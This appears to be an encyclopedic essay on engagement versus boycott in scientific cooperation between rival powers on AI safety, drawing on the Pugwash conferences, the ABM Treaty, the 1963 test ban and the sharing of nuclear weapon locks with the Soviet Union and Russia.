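# Engagement versus boycott in scientific cooperation between rival powers on AI safety

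## What engagement and boycott mean, and how their effects are judged

Scientists who fear a technology often have colleagues in a rival state who work on the same technology and may share the fear. They can keep dealing with those colleagues or refuse to. Scientists have argued for at least a century about which course does more good, in disputes over wars, nuclear weapons and the treatment of dissidents. In artificial intelligence (AI), the argument is now mainly about the United States and China. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers in those two countries collaborate more than researchers in any other pair. The two governments have cooperated on AI far less than the researchers have.

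Suppose a colleague in Beijing invites a safety researcher at an American university to a private meeting on the risks of advanced AI. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give a reason to accept in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings. If experts from both countries publish a shared statement of concern, each side has less cause to think that the other will ignore any safety measure it adopts. The guide also lists risks: observers at home may think the researcher is dealing with an adversary, officials may think she is conducting foreign policy without permission, and talk about making AI safe may turn into talk about making it more powerful. If she declines, she avoids these risks, but she learns nothing about what worries her colleague's laboratory, and the Chinese government may not notice that she stayed away.

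### Kinds of contact and kinds of refusal

Engagement means continued scientific contact with people or institutions in a rival state, from talks to joint research. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties endorse a common aim and then act on their own, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul statement on AI. The American and British AI Safety Institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

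Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one means talks between governments, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track two means talks between private experts, such as the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, whose signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that some officials attend. Pacific Forum, an American research institute, has run both track 1.5 and track two US–China dialogues on nuclear strategy. The labels go back to Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), called official diplomacy "Track One" and everything unofficial "Track Two" in 1980.

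The tracks are not fully separate. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors and has funded several of these dialogues, says in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that participants on both sides usually brief their governments afterwards, and that Chinese participants come only with the Communist Party's permission. Scientists at a "private" meeting can therefore expect officials in both capitals to hear about it.

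A boycott is a refusal by scientists or their organisations to deal with a country, institution or event, meant as protest or pressure. Boycotters may stay away from conferences, withhold data, or decline to referee papers. In 2007 the congress of the University and College Union, a British lecturers' union, passed a motion for a boycott of Israeli academics, then dropped it on legal advice. Rodin and Yudkin (2010), in *Academic Boycotts*, would class that proposal as indirect if its real target was the Israeli state, because a direct boycott aims to punish or change the conduct of the people it excludes. People excluded by a direct boycott can at least grant what the boycotters ask.

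Exclusion occurs when law or sanctions, rather than a protest, bar some scientists from participating. A researcher who cannot get a visa for a conference is excluded. Her loss may be the same as under a boycott, but nobody has made a demand of her, so she can do nothing to end it. In a partial boycott, scientists refuse some forms of contact and keep others. They might end joint research but keep meeting to discuss how to prevent a war. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) favours another version in its *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024), in which academics may boycott an institution but should not target individual scholars there for publishing, lecturing or collaborating.

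### Who decides

Rodin, a philosopher, and Yudkin, a biochemist, do not want individuals to decide alone whether to boycott. They fear that national hostility will cloud the judgement, and that a boycott which others think partisan will provoke a round of retaliation. Under their scheme, universities deal with misconduct first, national academies or funding agencies step in if the universities fail, and a coalition of academies from many countries authorises a boycott only after that. The AAUP had opposed systematic academic boycotts since 2006, but in August 2024 it adopted the position that each academic and student should be free to choose, with no punishment for either choice. Rodin and Yudkin worry mostly about scholars wronged by a boycott, while the AAUP worries mostly about colleagues at home who might be disciplined by an employer or government.

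Both schemes fit universities better than they fit AI. Companies do much of the most advanced AI work, and they can forbid their staff to attend meetings. Funders decide which meetings happen. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of one session at $100,000 to $300,000, and it prefers organisers who can reach senior policymakers. Governments hold the widest powers, since they issue visas and write the sanctions lists and export rules that academics may have to consult before working with a foreign partner. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 also makes certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

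### Norms, leaks and legitimacy

Supporters of engagement hope above all for norm transfer. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test, use or limit a dangerous technology, and norm transfer happens when one side adopts a norm or practice that it learned from the other. The weakest evidence of transfer is a change in what people say. In *Talking to the Enemy* (RAND, 2007), a study of track two talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye found that senior Iranian advisers gave speeches that mirrored the language of the dialogue groups. A change in practice is stronger evidence. For example, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, a measure that participants in unofficial talks had discussed earlier. A record showing that an official took the idea from the talks when nobody in his own government was proposing it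 would be stronger still.

Critics worry most about capability leak, the passing of knowledge that helps a rival build stronger or more dangerous systems. In AI, knowledge about safety overlaps with knowledge about capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both easier to control and more useful. Showing that a leak occurred requires evidence that the rival gained an ability after the contact, that a participant had the knowledge to give, and that the rival could not have read it in a journal. Such evidence rarely surfaces, since the side that gained has reason to hide it and the side that lost may classify it. Guest and colleagues expect safety dialogues to add little to the risk, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who thinks sharing it would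 be harmful will keep quiet at the meeting too. This argument is persuasive for a two-day discussion but less so for joint laboratory work, where tacit knowledge (know-how that documents do not capture) can pass without anyone choosing to share it.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish this harm from a related one, in which participants reveal how capable their country's systems are. A rival may use that information to target a weakness or act more boldly, but does not learn from it how to build anything.

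Legitimacy is the standing that a government or institution gains, at home or abroad, when respected scientists deal with it. It can be judged by whether state media publicise the meeting, whether officials cite it to other countries, and whether critics at home lose ground. A government may also demand concessions in return for contact, and Guest and Williams note complaints from American policymakers that the United States has to make them to China to get any dialogue. Organisers cannot fully avoid conferring legitimacy, because the eminent guests who help persuade a minister to read the summary also raise the host's standing. Founders Pledge counts an "aura of authority and legitimacy" among the things that help a dialogue to influence decision-makers.

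### Why cause is hard to prove

Governments tend to permit contact when they already want agreement. Kaye found that ideas from unofficial talks reached officials more easily while official peace processes were moving forward, and that unofficial channels may be hardest to open when they are most needed. Talks and treaties will therefore appear together even if the talks have no effect. A statistical study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt suggests that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompany it. Founders Pledge, which would gain from a strong result, calls this weak evidence because the governments that permit unofficial talks may already be more willing to agree.

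The people who know what happened in a meeting also have a stake in its success. Organisers need further grants, participants like to think they mattered, and confidentiality rules keep outsiders from checking. Accounts of the meetings between American and Iranian experts, held while their governments had no formal relations, differ a good deal. In *Track II Diplomacy*, DiMaggio judges that these exchanges, which expanded between 1997 and 2005, had limited effect on official policy. Founders Pledge lists US–Iran track two talks among those that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Both may be right about different years, so the judgment may depend on when an account ends.

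Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contact. Betsill and Corell (2001) address a similar problem in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*. They define influence as outsiders intentionally passing on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. They recommend comparing several types of data and source, and controlling for over-determination, where more than one cause would have been enough to produce the result. For talks between scientists, that means finding the memo and the official who changed position, then checking whether a domestic adviser had already urged the same thing. Claims of harm need the same check. If the rival could have found a method in a published paper, its later use of that method is weak evidence that it learned the method at the meeting.

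The record of past boycotts may understate how well threatening one works. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk review research on economic sanctions, the closest thing to a boycott with a large statistical record. They find that threats work better than sanctions that governments go on to impose. If scientists' boycotts behave the same way, successful threats may end the dispute before anyone refuses to cooperate, leaving a record made up mostly of cases in which the threat had failed.

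### How unofficial talks could change policy

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a meeting, so the best available check on its effect is to identify the steps that should lead from it to a decision and look for evidence that they occurred.

Engagement can influence policy by spreading ideas. Founders Pledge describes a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts work out technical details that officials lack the time or knowledge to handle. Kaye divides the process into socialisation, in which a small influential group learns new concepts; filtering, in which the concepts spread through parliaments, media and civic groups; and policy adjustment. The process often fails at filtering. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in Middle Eastern track two talks during the 1990s, yet the ideas barely spread beyond them. Sometimes participants take the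 ideas into office themselves. A Pakistani general who had joined several dialogues and written a book in favour of cooperative security later became ambassador to Washington.

Talks might also teach officials what the other side intends. In the security dilemma, rival states each arm for defence, see the other's arming as a threat, and end up less safe. Founders Pledge cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example. The United States had renounced such weapons, but Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme and later defected, recalled that Soviet officials took continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of a hidden offensive effort. We can only guess whether more meetings would have changed their minds. Participants can lie, so what they say helps only if analysts can compare it with other evidence, such as satellite images or shipments of computer hardware.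 It is harder to fake small things, such as who attends, who defers to whom, and whether anyone listens to the safety expert. Better information can also lower trust. Kaye found that some participants left with a worse opinion of their adversary than they had when they arrived.

The remaining account concerns crises. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military reportedly believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former American defence official told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials conveyed this fear through track two and track 1.5 contacts, and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders, who telephoned to deny any such plan. General Mark Milley reportedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. The evidence for the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed interviewee, but it describes a specific chain of messages, which most accounts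 of "building trust" do not.

### How a boycott could work

A boycott may work by harming its target, but the record of sanctions gives reasons for doubt. Sanctions failed in about two-thirds of the almost 200 cases in a database that Biersteker and van Bergeijk use. They succeeded nearly half the time when trade with the sanctioning country exceeded a tenth of the target's economy, and narrow demands did better than vague ones. By analogy, scientists who had little contact with a country have little to withhold. Rodin and Yudkin add that academics seldom have much political power and that a regime can survive for years without foreign science. They put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a boycott to show a realistic mechanism by which it would work.

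A boycott meant to stigmatize requires less of its target than one meant to change its behaviour. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that United Nations sanctions meant to constrain a target or send a signal were effective 27% of the time, compared with 10% for those meant to force a change of behaviour. A signal can also reach third parties who were considering the same conduct. But it may backfire in the target country, where a government that controls the media can gain support by presenting the measure as an attack on the whole nation. The signal also depends on boycotts being rare, since scientists who boycott everyone don't single out any particular target.

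The AAUP stresses solidarity with dissidents as a motive for boycott. It holds that academics may legitimately refuse contact to protect colleagues who lack basic freedoms. This works only if the government comes to see that normal relations depend on how it treats those colleagues. Rodin and Yudkin object that academics are often among the most liberal people in their society, so a boycott can weaken the critics it is meant to help. It therefore matters a great deal whether the dissidents asked for the boycott and what happened to them afterwards.

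Some scientists refuse contact without expecting it to have any effect. Rodin and Yudkin accept such refusal when a researcher's own work contributes directly to a grave wrong, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently, because colleagues have a duty not to become accomplices. Living in an offending state or taking its money is not enough. By this standard, the American researcher with the invitation from Beijing would first have to find out what her colleague's laboratory builds and for whom.

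## The Pugwash conferences and limits on missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the standard example of successful engagement. They have brought together scientists from rival states to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran them for many years. Their best claim to have changed policy is on missile defence. American scientists thought missile defences were dangerous, some influential Soviet scientists came to agree, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting them.

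### From the manifesto to the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the press in London. It warned of the danger of nuclear war and asked scientists to meet, whatever their politics, to assess that danger. Eleven scientists and intellectuals had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April.

No Soviet scientist signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who replied, with the approval of the Communist Party leadership, that he wanted to edit the text in person. The historian Fabian Lüscher reconstructs these exchanges from Soviet archives in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*. In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in a Welsh village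 to plan the first Pugwash conference. When Russell asked about the uprising that had just begun in Hungary, Topchiev said he could not judge it because he had no Soviet newspapers with him and the English ones contradicted each other.

The organisers planned to meet in India but dropped the plan after the Suez crisis. They turned to Cyrus Eaton, a rich Canadian-born industrialist, who had offered within days of the manifesto to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. The seven Americans included Leo Szilárd, who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, the biochemist Paul Doty, and Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. China sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan but stopped taking part after 1960 and did not return until 1985.

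The party leadership approved every member of the Soviet delegation. Topchiev, a party member since 1932, led the delegation, which also included Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

The delegates received written directives before later conferences. The twelve pages of directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, told them to rally the other scientists behind a ban on nuclear tests, bring up the recent launch of Sputnik, and deny that civil nuclear power endangered health. Before the 1959 meeting at Baden in Austria, the Academy instructed them to rebut Western objections that a test ban would be hard to police. Afterwards they filed reports stressing how closely they had kept to the party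 line. Lüscher points out that little evidence survives of what people said informally between sessions. This matters because most of the persuasion on missile defence seems to have happened in informal talks.

### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming missile before it reaches its target. American scientists came to believe that a nationwide ABM system would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the country must be able to launch 200 to maintain the same threat. Adding warheads is the simplest and cheapest response to a defence, so the arms race speeds up.

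Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. If one country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, it can stop the remaining 100 and so avoid retaliation. Each country therefore has a reason to strike first if it fears an attack.

The American physicists also thought that fairly simple countermeasures would defeat any such system. The danger remained, because a cautious government would still have to plan for the other side's defence working.

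The argument against missile defence assumes that peace rests on each side's ability to hit back, an idea Soviet officials did not accept in the 1950s. In 1959 Szilárd sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a paper defending a balance of terror. Topchiev passed it to the party's Central Committee but advised against publishing it, describing it as an appeal for "a cynical price list of cities". The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, so its generals had little reason to worry that defences would reward whoever struck first.

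### How Soviet scientists changed their minds

The fullest account of what happened next is *Unarmed Forces* (1999) by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who interviewed participants and worked in Soviet archives. Rani tests his account step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The best-supported step is the change of mind by the head of the Soviet delegation, a post that the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over in 1964. Sources differ on the details, but they suggest that the delegation's head was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and had warmed to it by later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited the change to the informal meetings in between.

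Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, also dates the decisive conversations to 1964, when the Americans proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. He names two Soviet scientists who later helped to persuade their government: Millionshchikov, and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent years afterwards to the Federation of American Scientists. According to the letter, American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. Several years of conversation could account for both dates.

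Much of the discussion took place outside the main conferences. At Lac Beauport in 1958, Szilárd suggested that ten to fifteen Americans and Soviets meet separately to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev, and the first such meeting followed the Moscow conference of late 1960. It grew into the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Rani concludes from Evangelista's evidence that the Americans needed this extra contact to persuade the Soviets, and that without Pugwash the two sides would not have known each other well enough to arrange it.

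At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against them. Their disagreement suggests that the Soviet delegation was not reading from a script, and it caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow.

### From the scientists to the Soviet leaders

A handful of people decided Soviet policy on arms control, among them the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister Aleksei Kosygin. Soviet scientists had good access to this group, and some worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) argues that this respect gave Soviet scientists privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. Kosygin's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, a specialist on the United States, attended several Pugwash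 meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Soviet officials also sat in on a session of the bilateral study group in December 1967.

There is much less evidence that anyone used this access to argue against ABMs. Rani finds only very limited signs that scientists appealed directly to the leaders. The most explicit document is a September 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash, which Evangelista found among Millionshchikov's papers. In it, the Soviet group told the Academy that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals, and listed six resulting agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The group was reporting to its supervisor and had every reason to claim as much credit as it could.

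The ABM Treaty, signed in 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Soviet officials had justified the limits, in public and in private, with the same reasoning as the American scientists. This is evidence that they understood the argument, though they may also have borrowed its language to please the American negotiators.

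### Other explanations for the treaty

Soviet leaders might have signed without any help from Pugwash. The strongest alternative explanation is that they had already given up on the technology. Soviet ABM projects had run into trouble, and if the leaders' advisers all thought that a useful defence was impossible, they lost nothing by accepting a ban. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. If both things were true, they could have signed without caring whether defences were destabilising.

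Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument through official American diplomacy. American experts had worked it out at home, and the American government adopted it as a basis for the negotiations, so Soviet leaders would have heard it from officials before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the treaty. Rani answers that private scientists were more believable. An American official had an obvious interest in talking the Soviets out of a weapon, whereas a physicist they had known for years could argue from the Soviet point of view and return to the subject if the first attempt failed. This is plausible for the Soviet scientists but less clear for Brezhnev, who heard the argument second-hand.

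Cost is a weaker explanation. Soviet leaders felt the expense of the arms race, and Khrushchev complained in 1960 that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them". But the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, which suggests the leaders could still find money for weapons they wanted.

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had reached parity, or rough equality with the United States in long-range missiles, which explains much of the timing of its agreement to arms limits. Any earlier freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority. During the 1960s Soviet strategy also moved away from striking first and towards surviving an attack and retaliating. A country that relies on retaliation has its own reason to want limits on its rival's defences. Pugwash scientists may have encouraged this shift, and the president of the Soviet Academy argued for deterrence at an important meeting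 on offensive forces, but much of the pressure for the shift came from the military.

Rani thinks it about equally likely that the Soviet leaders had lost faith in ABMs and that they still had hopes for them. The scientists' warnings would have been needed only if the leaders still had hopes, so there is at best an even chance that Pugwash decided the matter, and less if American negotiators could have made the case on their own. Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. That seems to overstate Pugwash's effect on the treaty, but it is fair credit to the scientists, because at least one senior Soviet figure changed his mind after talking with Americans, when he had few other ways to hear their argument in person. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash reached the same view by reading American writings, but Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent-minded.

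The conferences spread a norm among scientists, and a link from there to the state is plausible but unproven. The value of any such influence depends on what the treaty achieved. Neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack, so the treaty's direct effect on the arms race was probably small. Its larger benefit was that, together with the limits on offensive missiles signed at the same time, it made later arms control talks easier.

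### The test ban of 1963

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences dealt with a ban on nuclear tests. Their clearest route to American policy was through Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised President Eisenhower. After the Lac Beauport conference, Wiesner reported that a ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work on a ban with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy. He then became Kennedy's science adviser. In 1987 he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his efforts for a treaty.

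The Soviet government proposed a testing moratorium without inspections in June 1957, before the first Pugwash conference met, so Pugwash did not have to persuade it that testing should stop. The dispute was over inspection, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the issue by allowing tests to continue underground, where they were hardest to detect. Scientists' appeals also did not stop the Soviet government from testing when it wanted to. Khrushchev resumed testing on 30 September 1958, ten days after a Pugwash conference in Austria ended with a public declaration on the nuclear danger.

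The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the American and Soviet governments a strong motive to reach some agreement, and there were other unofficial go-betweens, notably the American magazine editor Norman Cousins. Pugwash probably helped Wiesner judge what the Soviets would accept, which is a smaller achievement than changing their minds. In 1963 its participants also discussed more technical safeguards, such as locks for nuclear weapons.

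### The charge of Soviet propaganda

In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, published a staff study of Pugwash. Dodd called the conferences "communist conclaves". The study held that Soviet scientists arrived bound by party dogma and that the Western ones "have not been able to compete" with them. The historian Paul Rubinson, writing in Kraft and Sachse's volume, describes the complaint as being that Western scientists lost arguments, rather than that they gave away secrets. The study's evidence was thin and came largely from friendly coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers such as *The Daily Worker*.

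The Soviet archives support much of what Dodd suspected about Moscow's intentions. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Central Committee that the movement of scientists against testing could strengthen the Soviet case. The Committee ordered a press campaign and a mass meeting. Within weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing their government's proposal, and more than 2,000 had gathered in Moscow. When Topchiev asked permission to hold a Pugwash conference in Moscow, he wrote that it would be "politically advantageous for us". In 1960 the Soviet government gave Eaton the Lenin Peace Prize, and American anti-communists brought up the award for years.

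The archives do not support the view that Western scientists at Pugwash were Soviet dupes. The Soviet report on the 1960 Moscow conference complained that Doty and other Americans had started arguments from the beginning, although the public statement called the atmosphere cordial. The Soviet state also did not always see Pugwash as its own instrument. In the early years, the Foreign Ministry preferred openly pro-communist organisations, and Evangelista found that Khrushchev had to overrule it. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

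The US government also tried to influence its scientists, though less forcefully. The State Department quietly briefed American participants but sent no official representative, so that it could disown any conclusions it disliked. In September 1964 it disliked the conclusions of the conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, where a working group opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote to the physicist Bernard Feld, an organiser of the American group, that such statements served Soviet propaganda.

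Feld answered that the Soviets might sometimes "achieve some small propaganda advantage", but that talking to some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth it. His colleague Bentley Glass said that the statement reflected real American doubts about the NATO plan and was not the result of Soviet trickery. In 1998, Rotblat conceded that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but said that most were genuine scientists. Rubinson thinks that the Americans never properly answered the charge. They argued that Soviet propaganda did not matter, which was unlikely to persuade officials who saw every Soviet gain as an American loss. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned Feld to take the complaint seriously, because Pugwash was most useful when the State Department could try out ideas there before they became policy.

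The suspicion did more harm in Washington than Dodd's study had done at first. Pugwash scientists had kept their access under Kennedy, but President Lyndon Johnson feared attacks from anti-communists and did not want scientists advising him on foreign policy. In September 1964 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to send the Karlovy Vary conference the usual presidential greeting. The American scientists were losing influence with their own government in the same year that the head of the Soviet delegation was coming round to their view of missile defence. At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld defended official American positions more than he otherwise would have because, as he told Rabinowitch, many people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test.

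## Nuclear weapon locks shared with the Soviet Union and Russia

The locks that came up at Pugwash in 1963 are called permissive action links, or PALs. A PAL prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, which senior commanders release only when they order the weapon's use. It guards against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who decides to act alone. Other parts of a weapon guard against accidents, for example by keeping stray electricity away from the detonators in a fire or crash. American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs while the United States was still fitting them to its own weapons. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories went much further and worked together on warhead safety.

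### From a coded switch to a built-in lock

By the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied airfields in Europe, where foreign pilots sat on alert in loaded aircraft. A team of American inspectors asked a young sentry at a German airfield how he would stop a pilot who tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

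According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the locks were a response to fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install locks. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. He chose from options set out by Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser who had been to Pugwash.

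Early PALs were electromechanical switches in the weapon's arming circuit. A soldier plugged in a portable box and entered a four-digit code. Some weapons had only a mechanical combination lock. Designers soon realized that a thief with tools and time could wire around the switch, so they buried later PALs deep inside the weapon. These accept six- or twelve-digit codes and lock up after too many wrong guesses. Some have several codes, so that one message can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. If anyone tries to bypass the lock, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory.

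An engineer can describe the early design in one sentence, as a coded switch in the arming circuit. Explaining a later design requires describing much of the warhead around it, because the lock has to be out of reach and break parts that are hard to replace.

### Telling Moscow, 1961–1963

An unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the American government had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked. To spread the idea, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962. Officials also briefed American academics, who raised the subject unofficially with Soviet scientists at Pugwash. It came up again at a meeting in Chicago.

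Knowing the general idea of a lock did not help Soviet designers build a more powerful bomb, so McNaughton could discuss it in public. His speech may also have reassured Soviet leaders that a West German pilot could not start a nuclear war on his own.

### Did Soviet forces adopt the locks?

There is only weak evidence for the claim, made in some accounts, that Soviet forces had adopted PALs by the end of the 1960s. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that early Soviet weapons had no such blocking devices and that these came "much later", without giving a date. He also warns that the record of Soviet nuclear incidents is fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

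Soviet leaders had less need of locks at first because they kept warheads and launchers apart. From 1958 a special directorate of the defence ministry held the warheads in its own stores. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Officers checked that an order to use the weapons was genuine by comparing its codes with codes they already held, but this could not physically stop an officer from firing a weapon once he had it. The main exception to separate storage was at sea, where crews took custody of the weapons when these were loaded onto their ship.

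This arrangement changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to keep missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Soviet engineers then designed a new command system. One of their criteria was that an unauthorised launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime, the system cannot carry out a launch order until the national leadership sends a "preliminary command". *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in an earlier book that Podvig edited, reports that the launch order then carries release codes down to the missiles, and that almost no information about the system is public.

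These controls serve much of the same purpose as a PAL, but Soviet engineers had their own reasons to build them, and they put the main block in the command network. Some individual weapons also had locks by the end of the Soviet period. In a Los Angeles Times (1991) report, Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, said that the country's 15,000 tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than its strategic ones. Tactical weapons are small battlefield weapons, like many of those that had worried Kennedy in Europe. If the American advice did shape Soviet practice, it seems to have had the least effect on tactical weapons, where the Americans thought locks mattered most.

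American forces were slow too, so a slow Soviet response doesn't prove that the advice was wasted. In 1974, when two NATO members were close to war, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons in Europe still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons there still relied on mechanical locks. But there is no evidence that a Soviet official took up the idea because he had heard it from an American.

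### Ding's theory of when rivals share

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States helped some rivals to secure their weapons and not others. He argues that the answer depends on how complex the technology is, and people who write about AI have since applied his argument to AI safety techniques. A country can share the idea of a simple device in a speech or a conversation and leave the rival to build its own. Complex devices require tacit knowledge, which engineers can pass on only by working together, and they involve secret weapon designs. Each side must then trust the other's engineers not to pry or mislead. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier technical contact on easier problems.

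He studied four cases and interviewed 20 people. The cases are grouped below by the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides.

| | Little trust from earlier technical contact | Trust built by earlier technical contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: the United States shared the idea of the PAL | None of the four cases |
| **Complex technology** | Pakistan, after 2001, and China, in the 1990s: the United States did not share PALs | Russia, 1994–2007: the laboratories shared safety and security technology |

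Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize a Pakistani weapon, and they considered offering PALs. By then a good PAL was part of the warhead, so to fit one, Americans would have had to learn about Pakistani designs or reveal something of their own. The two countries' weapons engineers also had no history of working together. The United States helped with security measures outside the weapon, such as equipment for guards. China had asked for PALs in the 1990s and did not get them either.

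### The warhead exchange with Russia

Russia is Ding's only case of rivals sharing complex technology, so his theory depends heavily on it. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of 22 American and Russian participants, nearly all of whom are proud of the work. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a Physics Today review of the book on these exchanges, notes that Hecker, who edited the book, had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and was a central participant in the exchanges.

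Several Russians trace the trust to 1988, when the two governments jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet side worried that an American cable for measuring the size of the blast would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the bomb. At first its scientists could hardly explain the worry without giving away the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Evgeny Avrorin of the Snezhinsk weapons laboratory says this taught both sides to work at the edge of classified subjects.

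In 1992 American engineers began designing accident-resistant containers for the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian warheads. To do this they needed sensitive information about the cores' size and heat output. That December, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, the Russian visitors asked to discuss the dismantling of the warheads themselves. The US government was slow to reply, but the American laboratories got permission to hold seminars in the meantime. There were four between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. Rodion Voznyuk, also of Snezhinsk, recalls that the seminars showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

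The formal negotiations then took only three short rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994, and it came into force in June 1995. This sequence fits Ding's theory well, because each step was a little more sensitive than the one before.

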